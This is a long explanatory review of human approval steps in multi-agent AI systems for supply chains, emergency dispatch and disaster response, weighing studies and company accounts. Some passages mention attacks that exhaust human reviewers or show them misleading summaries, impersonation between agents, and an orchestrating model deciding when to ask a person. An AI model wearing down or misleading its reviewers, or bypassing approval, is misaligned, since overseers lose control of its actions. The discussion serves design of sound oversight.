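| Disruption monitoring | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Knowledge graph query | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Risk manager | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Action plan | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.899 |

The paper's headline range of 0.962 to 0.991 covers only the first three agents. The agent that writes the plan for the reviewer scored 0.899.

The experts calculated their risk scores with the system's own formula and chose their actions with its thresholds, so a high F1 score shows only that the agents follow these rules reliably. It doesn't show whether replacing the supplier would have been a good decision, which can't be determined from invented scenarios.

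The test also counted a risk score as correct if it was within 0.1 of the expert's, so a score of 0.585 would have passed when the expert gave 0.635, even though the two lead to different recommendations. The separate test of the action plan could still have caught the wrong action.

When the system failed, it tended to fail completely. The risk manager's recall averaged 0.962 with a standard deviation of 0.196, which is about as large as it can be for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Nearly every scenario must therefore have scored either 1 or 0. AlMahri and colleagues explain that if the first agent extracts the wrong names from the article, the database search finds no disrupted chains, the risk manager has nothing to score, and the next agent has no decisions to make.

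In that case the reviewer receives no proposal, so a review placed after the action plan can't catch the error. The result looks the same as a correct finding that the company has no exposure, which was the right answer in seven of the scenarios. A company could reduce the risk by sending someone a short notice of every "no exposure" result, listing the countries, industries and companies that the first agent took from the article.

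Human evaluators also graded the text of the action plans on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave the replacement recommendations 0.910 for being easy to act on and 0.763 for accuracy. The section on how the disruption affects the network scored only 0.317 for accuracy. AlMahri and colleagues suspect the model did poorly at turning long lists of supply chains into prose. The database search itself was very accurate, so the evidence package should include the chains exactly as the database returned them. That way, the manager doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

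AlMahri and colleagues did not evaluate the other three agents: product search, the network visualiser and alternative sourcing. The candidates that people check at the second review therefore come from an agent with no measured error rate. They also did not test either of the human reviews. They leave for future work how supply-chain managers would use the recommendations, including whether the managers' decisions would improve and how long those decisions would take.

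A full run took 3.83 minutes on average (range 1.67 to 6.78) and cost $0.0836 in language model fees. AlMahri and colleagues compare that time with the five days companies typically take to respond to a disruption. The five-day figure comes from a survey of 1,800 supply-chain leaders published by Kinaxis, which sells planning software. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the 3.83 minutes end with a recommendation and include no human review. Someone also had to find the article and enter it, since the system has no connection to live news. If the first reviewer took two hours to decide, the agents would account for about 3% of the total time. The system probably still saves a lot of analysis time, because tracing thousands of suppliers by hand is slow.

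All seven agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now several generations old. A current model would probably extract names more reliably and describe the network more accurately, so those error rates may be out of date. But it would not change the weights in the formula or update the supplier map. AlMahri and colleagues haven't compared their system with a commercial product, or with an ordinary program that runs the same tools in a fixed order. Much of the accuracy comes from the database and the calculator, and it is unclear how much the agents add.

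### What companies let their agents do

Companies now use similar systems in daily operations, though they publish much less about them. One of the more detailed accounts is Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026), a case study of an unnamed consumer goods maker. The company's monitoring agent watches orders, sales and stock, and calls on other agents only when something departs from the plan. Five days into a month, demand in the East region was more than 5% above plan, and the system forecast that it would reach 30% above plan from day 18. There were also signs that a competitor had run out of stock.

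A second agent raised the forecast for that region. A third projected that the East warehouse would run out of stock within 14 days and that the service level would drop from 96% to just over 80%, against a target of 95%. A fourth compared the options, found that rushing production would be slow and expensive, and recommended moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse with a surplus. The planners received the recommendation with its cost, its expected effect and a confidence level. The monitoring and analysis ran automatically, but the planners had to approve the transfer and carry it out.

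Despite the article's title, this process keeps a human in the loop, because no stock moves until a planner agrees. The article also says that the agents prevented a stockout. Its evidence is a projection that the transfer would bring service back above the target, which cannot show what customers actually received.

At BMW, the agents can finish some cases without a person. BMW Group (2026) describes a system that keeps track of about 250,000 specialised tools, such as casting moulds, many of them at suppliers' sites. It drafts inventory orders, sends them to the suppliers, reviews the replies and approves the cases it finds unproblematic. Employees handle the cases that need specialist knowledge. The system grew out of AIconic, a multi-agent tool for purchasing. BMW Group's *Greater efficiency and productivity with artificial intelligence* (2025) presented AIconic as a way to find information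 and support decisions. It had ten agents at that time, and Automotive Logistics reported that BMW planned to let it perform tasks without human supervision.

BMW divides the work differently in its fleet business, Alphabet. An agent reads emails from corporate customers, transfers the details to internal systems and prepares an offer, and employees review and correct the proposals. BMW Group says this replaces around 90% of the tasks previously done by hand, but it doesn't explain how it counted them. Anyone who wanted to copy the tool inventory design would most need to know what makes a case unproblematic and how often the system approves one that it should have passed to a person, but BMW Group doesn't say either.

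The logistics company C.H. Robinson (2026) uses a pair of agents to deal with missed pickups and describes no approval step for them. When a truck fails to collect a shipment, one agent calls the carrier to find out why, and the other decides what to do next. Together they can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at the same time. The company says it has automated 95% of these checks, saves more than 350 hours of work a day, and has cut unnecessary return trips by 42%. A wrong decision usually wastes a truck journey or delays a shipment by a day, which helps explain why the company might accept automatic action on routine cases.

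Walmart (2025) combines both approaches. One system detects that stock is in the wrong place and redirects it automatically. Separate agents answer employees' questions, such as which items arrived short, and recommend next steps that employees can take or ignore.

An executive at the software company SAP told TechTarget that businesses still want a person to approve decisions that involve several companies and affect commitments to customers. That fits Walmart, which moves its own stock, but it fits the other cases less well. The consumer-goods company required approval to move stock between two of its own warehouses, while BMW's agents deal with outside suppliers and C.H. Robinson's deal with outside carriers. The likely cost of a mistake seems to explain these choices better than whether other companies are involved.

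None of these accounts specifies whether the automatic permissions become stricter during a disruption. They do for the stock-replenishment agent in *Think Before You Act*, with an extra check that added only 0.6 seconds. It is also hard to compare how much freedom companies give their agents, because researchers have no settled way to define or measure autonomy in supply chains (*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, 2026).

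The performance figures come from the companies themselves and should be read with some care. C.H. Robinson's 42% is a specific figure that the company could count from its own records, though the release doesn't give the period or the method. "Up to a day faster", from the same release, describes only the best case. Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0* says that AI in logistics saves its teams "hundreds of hours each month" but gives no baseline, and the page ends by inviting readers to contact the company about its products.

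An acceptance rate can fail to show whether a person made the decision. General Mills, the food company, uses a system that checks thousands of orders and suggests cheaper or more reliable ways to ship them. In 2024 its software supplier, Palantir, wrote in *Building an Intelligent AI Driven Supply Chain at General Mills* that a "human-in-the-loop" accepted more than 70% of the recommendations. A General Mills executive said in Procurement Magazine's *General Mills* that 70% were "automatically accepted". This could mean that the company had removed the approval step for those shipments, or only that planners were accepting the recommendations without changes.

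The savings are just as hard to interpret. Palantir put them at $40,000 a day, or $14 million a year. General Mills later told investors, according to Food Dive, that AI models that assess more than 5,000 shipments a day had saved over $20 million since its 2024 fiscal year. To check either figure, an outsider would need to know what the same shipments would have cost without the recommendations, and how many of the accepted changes the planners would have made anyway.

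## Emergency dispatch and disaster response

In the port-closure example, an unanswered approval request does little harm at first because the factory can run on its stock for a few more days. In an emergency, waiting for approval could keep an ambulance in its station while a patient stops breathing. Requiring a person's approval before acting is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and it often isn't in emergency work, where some decisions are due within minutes and others within seconds.

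The people who make these decisions also work from poor information. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists vague symptoms, distressed callers, language barriers and mental overload among the difficulties of medical dispatch. Several people may report the same accident and contradict each other. A dispatcher often has to act on the first report and correct the response as better information arrives.

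Correcting a decision doesn't always undo its harm. A dispatcher can turn an ambulance around, but the next patient has still waited longer for it. People can return home after a needless evacuation, whereas an evacuation order is useless if it comes after the fire has cut the road.

Emergency services already have rules about who decides. A dispatcher sends ambulances under a written protocol, an incident commander directs the crews at a fire, and in many places another official, such as a sheriff, can order an evacuation. A multi-agent system has to send each request for a decision to the person with the authority to make it. If it sends an evacuation recommendation to a commander who cannot order evacuations, the commander has to pass it on, which delays the decision.

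### An emergency call

Suppose a woman calls because her husband has collapsed on the stairs, and a minute later a neighbour calls to say that he tripped and is talking. Li and colleagues divide such a call into six phases. The call-taker collects the location and the nature of the problem, asks about the scene, and in the third phase sends units, before anyone has all the details. New details then go to the crew as they come in, the caller gets instructions such as how to give chest compressions, and the call ends when the crew takes over.

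Specialised agents could do much of the work that supports the dispatcher's decisions. One could transcribe two calls and detect that they share an address, another could fetch the protocol for a collapse, and a third could list the nearest free ambulances. The system could require a person to approve the priority of the call, the units to send, and the decision whether to refer the caller elsewhere, such as to a nurse's telephone line.

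Current models can propose a priority for an emergency call fairly well, though European Union law treats this use as high-risk. In *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers*, Franke, Reuter-Oppermann and Mentler (2026) had GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate transcripts of emergency calls with the ABCDE scheme, a standard medical checklist that starts with the airway and breathing. The models did well without detailed guidelines and better with good ones. A live call is harder to rate than a transcript because the rating may be due while people are still giving conflicting accounts. Franke and colleagues also advise emergency services to consider carefully whether using such models is justified at all.

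Requiring the dispatcher to approve every rating would delay every call. If the system rates the collapse too high, an ambulance makes a needless trip, but if it rates the collapse too low, the man may die. A sensible design would therefore let the agents raise a priority at once but require the dispatcher's approval to lower it. The dispatcher would then receive the neighbour's report as a reason to downgrade the call, while the ambulance kept driving.

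Needless trips take ambulances away from other patients. "We only have so many units in the station," Seattle's fire chief said in KIRO 7's *'Humans must be in the loop'* (2026). The agents could therefore send the first ambulance under the protocol without asking the dispatcher, and leave decisions about scarce resources, such as the region's only rescue helicopter, to the dispatcher.

### A wildfire

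A large wildfire lasts for days or weeks, so there is more time to review some decisions, such as how many people to assign. *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends the personnel and budget for each day of a fire.

The system starts from hot spots that satellites detect. Ordinary software groups nearby spots, draws an outline around each group, and looks up the closest fire stations, the population inside the outline, the terrain and the weather. It writes the results into a short summary with fixed fields and units, because language models handle raw map data poorly. It also finds similar days from earlier fires. A language model then rates six factors, such as the weather risk and how easily crews can reach the fire, and makes its recommendation. A checking program sends the answer back if the units are wrong or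 a value is outside set limits. From the second day on, the model also receives its previous answer and a list of what has changed since.

Chen and colleagues compared the recommendations with daily records from five large California fires of 2020. They tested ten language models against simpler methods, including a physical formula that estimates the workload from the fire's heat and size. For personnel, no model had a lower average error than the formula on every fire, but three did on four of the five. One model, o3-mini, had an error 73% lower than the formula's on one fire and 29% higher on another. A commander cannot know in advance whether the model or the formula will be more accurate on a given fire, so the evidence package should show the two estimates side by side.

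The records list what the agencies sent, which may not be what the fires needed. If an agency sent too few crews, a model that recommended enough would score badly. No commander used the recommendations in this test, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would have improved them.

An evacuation order, unlike a staffing plan for tomorrow, may not be able to wait an hour for approval. Agents could prepare most of the order in advance, including the zones, the routes and the wording of the public message. The official could then approve it zone by zone, so that doubts about one zone don't delay the order for the others. The official would also need to know how old the information is. Each satellite that maps hot spots passes over a given place only about twice a day, so the map can be hours behind a crew's radio report.

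### What three research systems test

Few studies of multi-agent systems for emergencies test the step where a person makes the decision. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests it for a small group of drones.

An operator sending drones to a collapsed building normally has to find its coordinates, plan a route for each drone, set the sensors and position another drone to relay the radio signal. In one framework, the operator instead describes the goal aloud or marks it on an image. One model transcribes the speech and another describes what the drones' cameras show. A central language model then divides the mission among three drones, which map the area, search for body heat and relay the signal, and writes the program that will fly them.

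The operator sees a plain-language summary, the program itself and, on request, the model's reasoning. If the operator rejects the plan, the objection becomes a high-priority constraint and the system plans again. No drone flies until the operator confirms the plan, so this is a human-in-the-loop system, although Ji and colleagues call it "human-on-the-loop".

Ten operators, from novices to experts, tested four methods in a flight simulator. Each operator tried every method in ten randomly generated disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. A mission failed if a drone hit an obstacle, entered a dangerous wind zone or flew out of radio range.

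| Method | Successful missions | Survivors found | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the program by hand | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Basic language model, without the framework's knowledge base | 11% | 68.5% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Framework without human review | 62% | 79.8% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| Framework with human review | 94% | 94.8% | 463 s | 28.3 |

Human review reduced the failures from 38 in 100 missions to 6 and added an average of 76 seconds. This is good evidence that review can be worth the delay, at least in a simulator with an attentive operator.

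It is less clear how much of the gain came from the operator's judgement. Half of the failures without review involved wind zones, which appeared at random places after the first minute. Ji and colleagues describe an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the north-west quadrant. The planning model did not receive that alert. Sending weather data directly to the model might have prevented some of these failures without a person, but the test had no condition that would show how many.

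Other comparisons in the study also need care. The framework was 64% faster than operators who wrote and debugged Python code, but few rescue teams would work that way during a mission. Every operator also worked on every scene with all four methods, so some may have recognised a scene when they reviewed its plan. In the results table, workload was lower when operators reviewed plans than when they didn't (28.3 against 42.8), but the paper's text reverses the two numbers and describes review as a small extra burden. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gate made the operator's job easier or harder.

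WildfireGPT is meant to inform people who plan for fires. *A RAG-Based Multi-Agent LLM System for Natural Hazard Resilience and Adaptation* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes its three agents, which work in sequence. A profile agent asks about the user's job, location and concerns. A planning agent proposes which data and research to examine. An analyst agent carries out the plan, shows maps and charts, and makes recommendations. The user confirms the profile and can revise the plan before the analysis starts.

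This confirmation covers only the investigation, like the approval of the manager agent's plan in Microsoft's toolkit. The user decides later, outside the system, what to do about the fire risk. Xie and colleagues evaluated the system in ten case studies with specialists from Argonne National Laboratory, who each spent an hour with it. One case concerned building codes in an Oregon city over the next 30 years, and another concerned fire risk on an Arizona mountain over more than 50 years. The system's records of recent fires end in 2023, so it could not have guided crews at a live fire.

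The specialists judged whether the answers were relevant, well supported and easy to understand. Xie and colleagues did not separately measure whether the system had understood the user, because the user had confirmed the profile and plan. That assumes people notice mistakes in a summary they are asked to confirm. WildfireGPT includes a person at two points, but the study did not test whether either one catches errors, nor did it test the handoff of an operational decision.

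In DispatchMAS, a system by Li and colleagues, one agent plays the caller and another plays the dispatcher, with no person in the call. The caller's story comes from hospital records, and the caller may be the patient, a bystander, a relative, someone partly responsible for the emergency, a person who speaks little English, or several people who contradict each other. After every turn, a classifier assigns the call to one of 32 types of complaint, and the dispatcher agent receives the instructions for that type. The dispatcher agent can also contact other services, such as the police, which are also played by a language model.

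Four physicians read 100 simulated calls. They judged that the dispatcher agent contacted the right services in 94% of cases, gave advice in 91%, and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. In 37% of cases, they gave the number of questions only a middling score. Among the failures, Li and colleagues found calls in which the agent asked too many questions or settled on the wrong complaint too early. The 94% figure is less certain because the physicians differed in how often they thought the agent had contacted the right services.

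The physicians graded finished conversations and could not change whom the agent sent, so DispatchMAS doesn't test a handoff to a person. Li and colleagues calculated the reported response times, such as 1.8 seconds in life-critical cases, from the number of utterances, so these times don't show whether a dispatcher would have had time to step in. The paper presents the system mainly as a tool for training dispatchers and trying out protocols, and the evidence supports those uses better than use on real calls. A next step could be to let working dispatchers take over from the agent partway through a call and count how many of its mistakes they correct.

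### What emergency call centres use

In *Survey*, Carey (2026) reports that about 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure combines centres that use AI every day with those still considering it. The respondents thought AI should be used first for transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

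Transcription and translation software makes no decisions, but a mistake in an address can still send an ambulance to the wrong street. Software that answers non-emergency lines does more, because it speaks to the caller. The same employees often answer emergency and non-emergency calls. Non-emergency callers can wait up to 40 minutes, according to the co-founder of Aurelian, which sells such software, in FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026) reports that Aurelian's system has handled more than 220,000 non-emergency calls, according to Snohomish County, and that neighbouring Kitsap County also uses it. A regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts plans to introduce AI for non-emergency calls in stages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin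 Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

On non-emergency lines, the most important handoff is from the software to a person when a caller turns out to have an emergency. Someone may ring about a smell of gas, or a fall that later proves serious. The number of calls handled doesn't show how often the software recognised such cases or how quickly a dispatcher took over.

Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has monitored all of Seattle's medical 911 calls and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas. Most residents learned of this only in June 2026, from The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026). The Seattle Fire Department's *2023 annual report* mentioned "an AI component to our dispatch system" that would route calls more quickly, but few readers would have understood that software was suggesting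 which patients should speak to a nurse. In 2019, a city technology officer had recommended that the department plan to tell the public about its AI experiments, and had warned of possible racial and gender bias. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* found that this advice seems to have had little effect.

Corti's software prompts reach the dispatcher in the same way as a recommendation at an approval gate, though the software isn't described as a team of agents. The fire department says that the dispatcher makes the final decision. It first reported that transfers to the nurse line rose by 50% after the prompts began, but now says 32%. The Next Web interprets the rise as evidence that dispatchers follow the prompts more often than not, but the rise alone can't show that. If transfers rose from 100 a month to 132, dispatchers might have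 accepted 32 of 40 new suggestions, or 32 of 400. To measure the dispatchers' influence, the city would need to count the prompts as well as the transfers, and find out what happened to the patients in both groups. Researchers in Copenhagen used a randomised trial to study how dispatchers respond to software alerts about cardiac arrest.

Seattle lacks much of the information on what happens to patients after their calls are transferred. The fire chief acknowledged to KIRO 7 that the department wasn't tracking those calls, and FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to track ambulance waits. Patients faced risks even before the live AI prompts began. In 2022, a 71-year-old woman waited ten hours for an ambulance that the nurse line had ordered and never received care, according to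 Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance*. Dispatchers who never hear about such outcomes cannot learn which prompts to refuse.

### Plans for emergency operations centres

A city, county or state coordinates its disaster response from an emergency operations centre. Staff there handle requests for water, shelter and equipment, and usually have more time than a 911 dispatcher. The US Department of Homeland Security and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research laboratory, run a joint research and planning programme on how AI could help these centres. The programme has not put a system of agents into service.

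Early work on AI in emergency dispatch and disaster response consisted mostly of consultation. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research Final Summary Report* (Lesperance, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2024) drew on input from more than 230 people in government, universities and private organisations, and on over 500 publications. Many of the near-term uses it suggested were clerical, such as turning situation reports into slides and drafting press releases. These uses carry much less risk than an agent that assigns crews, because a person can correct a bad slide before anyone acts on it.

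The programme has since turned to agents. In 2025 it held three exercises with emergency managers, who discussed what technology they needed. Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, then worked through two imagined disasters, an earthquake and a terrorist attack with a swarm of drones, each from the perspective of a well-staffed city and of a small rural office. One diagram shows eight steps for handling a request for drinking water after the earthquake, in which the AI system finds the data it needs and prepares a response.

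Barr and colleagues divide such a system into eight layers and examine six of them, including data storage, communication between agents, and record-keeping. They leave out the layers for planning and decision-making and for finished applications, which were outside the project's scope. They therefore say a lot about how an agent could get reliable information on water supplies, but do not settle which deliveries it could order and which would need an official's approval.

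Information in emergency work is often on paper or in conversations, where agents can't reach it. If a road crew tells one official that a bridge is closed and nobody types this in, the agents may route a water delivery over that bridge. The official who approves the plan might catch the mistake, but only if the evidence package includes the route. In a small rural office, that official may also be answering the telephone and running the shelter, with several other requests waiting.

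### If the commander does not answer

Ji and colleagues' framework has no rule for what happens when the agents recommend an action, such as evacuating a valley, and the official who can order it is unreachable, for example in a helicopter with no signal. Its drones stay on the ground until the operator confirms, even though Ji and colleagues stress the importance of the first 72 hours after a disaster.

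Seattle's arrangement should work better when a dispatcher ignores a prompt, because the call can continue under the ordinary protocol and the caller gets the service that existed before the software. This works only while the centre has enough trained people to handle calls without the software.

If there is no ordinary procedure to fall back on, the designers need a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence for who holds a decision, for how long, and who takes it next if no answer comes. Researchers compared several such strategies in the DEFACTO simulations of city fires. The chain of command already determines who comes next, since an incident commander normally has a deputy, but someone still has to decide before the emergency how long to wait for each answer.

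The last step of the sequence can vary by decision. For a 911 call, the system could keep the higher priority and let the ambulance go. Few authorities would want software to order an evacuation by itself, but an official could authorise a weaker step in advance. For example, if a fire crosses a certain ridge, the system could send residents a message telling them to get ready to leave. The official would still be making the decision, but without knowing the circumstances of the particular fire.

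The system's next step should also depend on why the commander hasn't answered. If the network never delivered the request, the system should try another channel, such as a radio operator. If the commander has received the request but not opened it, the deputy may be the better person to ask. A commander who has opened it and is telephoning a crew to check the facts may just need another minute. To distinguish these cases, the system needs to record whether the request was delivered and opened, not just whether it was answered.

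A late answer can be as dangerous as no answer. For example, a system might pass a request to the deputy because the commander is out of range. The deputy orders the crews out of the valley, but the commander then comes back into range and approves the earlier plan to send them in. To prevent this, the system should cancel the commander's request when it passes the decision on, and tell both people who now holds it.

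## Three views of what the human decision should do

How long a system should wait for an unresponsive commander depends on what the commander's decision is for. If it is meant to supply facts the agents lack, anyone who knows those facts could make it. If it requires the commander's authority, for example to send crews into a valley, only the commander or an official deputy could make it. If the commander would have approved whatever the agents proposed, waiting has no benefit.

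Researchers and practitioners hold roughly three views of what the human decision should do. Supporters of *mandatory approval* want a person to approve every consequential action. Supporters of *selective review* want people to decide some cases and leave the routine ones to agents. *Approval sceptics* think a person's sign-off protects little and can give false assurance, so they would rely mainly on other safeguards. Few writers hold any of these views in pure form.

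### Mandatory approval

People often have information that agents lack. Zou and colleagues point out that human instructions leave a lot unsaid, and that an agent without the missing context may misread them and take the wrong action. The instruction "Find another source of controllers" leaves out that the company is suing one possible supplier, or that it plans to drop the product that uses the part. A manager may know both facts even if neither is in a database. Language models also produce false statements that look plausible, and someone who knows the business may recognise them.

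*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) makes human approval a fixed part of a military system designed for Brazil's navy, army and air force. An orchestrator divides a commander's request among specialised agents, which compare radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports, and suggest what to do. A person must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, and the agents cannot launch an attack themselves. Their other powers depend on the level at which the forces use them.

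| Level of use | What the agents may do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Search logistics, financial and maintenance data; write reports and analyses | Any action that directly affects operational systems |
| Strategic | Analyse intelligence and planning data; produce scenarios | All decisions, which belong to general officers and the Ministry of Defence |
| Operational | Combine information and propose courses of action | Approval by the operational commander |
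| Tactical | Read sensor data, possibly in real time; issue alerts and suggestions | Direct control of anything that affects weapons |

Even at the administrative level, where the agents have the most freedom, they can only look up information and write about it. Braga and colleagues limit the agents because errors build up over long tasks and an attacker may be able to impersonate one agent to another. In published tests, attacks on communication between agents succeeded up to 100% of the time when systems lacked adequate safeguards. The agents must therefore show the evidence behind each recommendation, so that the commander can accept or reject it under the rules of engagement. Nobody has yet built a prototype of the design.

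Approval can also matter because of who gives it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) lists the reasons scholars and officials want people to control the use of force: safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. (The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) A United Nations expert group is negotiating a text on autonomous weapons that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to the argument from dignity and responsibility, even software that always identified the right target would have no standing to order a strike. Similarly, a county may give its sheriff the power to order an evacuation even if someone else is better at predicting fires.

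Zou and colleagues argue that a human supervisor makes it easier to establish who is accountable for an agent's actions, because existing law doesn't hold the agent itself accountable.

Two people who both support mandatory approval today, but for different reasons, could disagree in a few years. Zou and colleagues expect the best amount of human involvement to fall as AI improves, presumably because people will have fewer errors to correct. But better accuracy is no reason to replace a commander whose role rests on authority.

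Some mistakes are also impossible to correct afterwards. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give the example of a nuclear false alarm. Computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. (The paper dates the alarm to 1980 but cites an article about one in 1979.)

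Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face consider what happens to fourteen values, such as accuracy and privacy, as users give up more control. They conclude that the risk rises for nine of the values, and they see both benefits and risks for the other five. These judgements are based on research and product descriptions, so they don't show how often agents cause harm. One of the main worries is that steps that seem safe individually could combine in a harmful way.

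They conclude that people must be able to say "no" when a system departs from human goals. They oppose full autonomy, meaning agents that write and run their own code beyond preset limits. They accept systems that keep some human control, so their argument supports human approval before grave actions but doesn't require it before every action.

The main objection to mandatory approval is that people stop reading requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which can be tempting when a session would otherwise involve hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Because the study covers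 only reports of problems, it can't show what share of all users stop checking.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear human reviewers out. Other attacks would show reviewers a harmless-looking summary and rely on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

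Supporters reply that a system can ask less often and still ask when it matters. Zou and colleagues would let agents do many subtasks alone and involve people only at critical decision points. They describe the trade-off with a formula for the usefulness of a system:

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

V is the value of a successful task, S is the success rate, C_h is the cost of people's time and C_e is the cost of errors. Suppose a successful emergency purchase saves a company €20,000. Without review, the agents succeed 90% of the time and their errors cost €3,000 on average, so U is €15,000. A €100 review that raises the success rate to 95% and cuts the error cost to €1,000 increases U to €17,900. For a €30 box of screws, the same review would cost more than it saved unless a mistake could do damage far beyond the price.

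Zou and colleagues include delay in this calculation and admit that it is a valid concern in some urgent work. They also accept that human feedback is sometimes wrong, but argue that it often contains knowledge the agents lack, and that agents without any feedback may keep repeating their own biases. Braga and colleagues apply their gate regardless of the calculation's result, but they propose to measure its burden in a simulated exercise by recording how long approvals take and how often people override the agents.

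### Selective review

Zou and colleagues' formula already favours leaving the screws to the agents, and supporters of selective review would leave most other routine work to the agents too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argued in a response to a US government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers.

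One reason is speed. C.H. Robinson's agents would be much slower if an employee had to approve each call to a carrier. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that a system that asks for confirmation of every action can remove the benefit of delegating. It proposes using human judgement where that could change the decision, and leaving checks to code where code is faster and more reliable. In the port closure, software can confirm the part number, but the manager is better placed to decide whether keeping a particular customer happy justifies the higher price.

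Attention is limited too. A manager with eight hours to review 240 requests has two minutes for each. With 12 requests, the manager has 40 minutes for each, enough to call the supplier and ask about the connector.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to review more cases can make a system less safe. Each request uses some of the reviewer's attention and makes them a little more likely to approve the next one without thinking. Beyond a certain point, the harm from this fatigue outweighs the benefit of more review. The paper demonstrates the effect in a setting with language-model agents and concludes that the safest share of cases to refer is below 100%. If that holds for real workplaces, a company that wants maximum safety should send only some cases to a person, even if it doesn't care about speed.

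Some people in business make a similar argument. In *When the machine should stop and call a human*, a Fortune opinion piece, Bolling (2026) describes attention as the scarce resource. Bolling wants companies to decide which decisions should stay human, and when a person needs to be involved and not just notified. Most of the examples are about relationships, such as recognising which customer needs a phone call instead of another automated email. Bolling runs a company that sells technology for managing investor relations, so this emphasis also suits its business.

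Selective review depends on choosing the right cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter with three steps:

1. Software blocks every action that matches a list of forbidden ones.
2. It allows every action that matches a list of low-risk ones.
3. It sends everything else to a person.

Designers classify actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage a mistake would do. A company might forbid payments to unfamiliar bank accounts, allow requests for price quotes, and send purchases to the manager. Any action on neither the forbidden nor the allowed list also goes to the manager. A broad definition of "low-risk" lets dangerous actions through, while very detailed lists are hard to maintain.

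Some products divide actions in a similar way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. It required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and it refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation or return control to a person, who can change the details or add context.

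*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that users tended to expand agents' permissions over time without reducing them again. Of the 21 systems it examined, 15 asked for approval during a run and 16 let users set an agent's permissions. The paper proposes warning users when several "always allow" choices have added up to a serious risk, and giving them an easy way to take permissions back. A company that let its agents buy freely during one port closure could then withdraw the permission when the port reopened.

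Critics of selective review can object that the software's choice of cases may matter more than the person's decisions. If the software treats a dangerous case as routine, no reviewer sees it, and the company may discover the mistake only after the damage is done. In AlMahri and colleagues' system, a wrong finding of "no exposure" would end the run without a proposal. Agents can also be too confident in their own answers, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found. Davidovic adds that when a language model runs the orchestration, it decides when to ask a person. Even if a programmer has written an explicit rule for this, the model may have to interpret it.

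*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) responds to this objection by taking the choice away from the agent. In its design, a separate program called a "legal interlock" uses written rules to determine which actions need approval. The agent cannot create, suppress or bypass an approval request. As in Bindschaedler and colleagues' guarded commits, the system carries out only the approved action and records who approved it. If the interlock sends too many requests, the system reduces the agent's permissions or requires a second approver.

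The interlock can apply only the distinctions in its rules, so a rule based on price would still allow the cheap order for the wrong fuse. A company could look for such gaps by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases the software allowed. *Law at the Speed of AI* also acknowledges that its design cannot guarantee that reviewers will judge well.

### Doubts about approval

Approval sceptics doubt that people can judge these cases well even when the system selects the right ones. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made an early version of this argument about industrial plants where a computer controlled the process while an operator watched for faults. Engineers had installed the computer because it could do the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the computer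 could take more factors into account, and do so faster, so the operator could judge only whether its decisions seemed acceptable.

Lack of practice makes it harder to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost the skill to run the plant by hand, and will need that skill most when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Supply-chain managers could lose skills in the same way. After three years of approving the agents' choices, a manager may know much less about the suppliers, and a newly hired manager may never have chosen a supplier without help.

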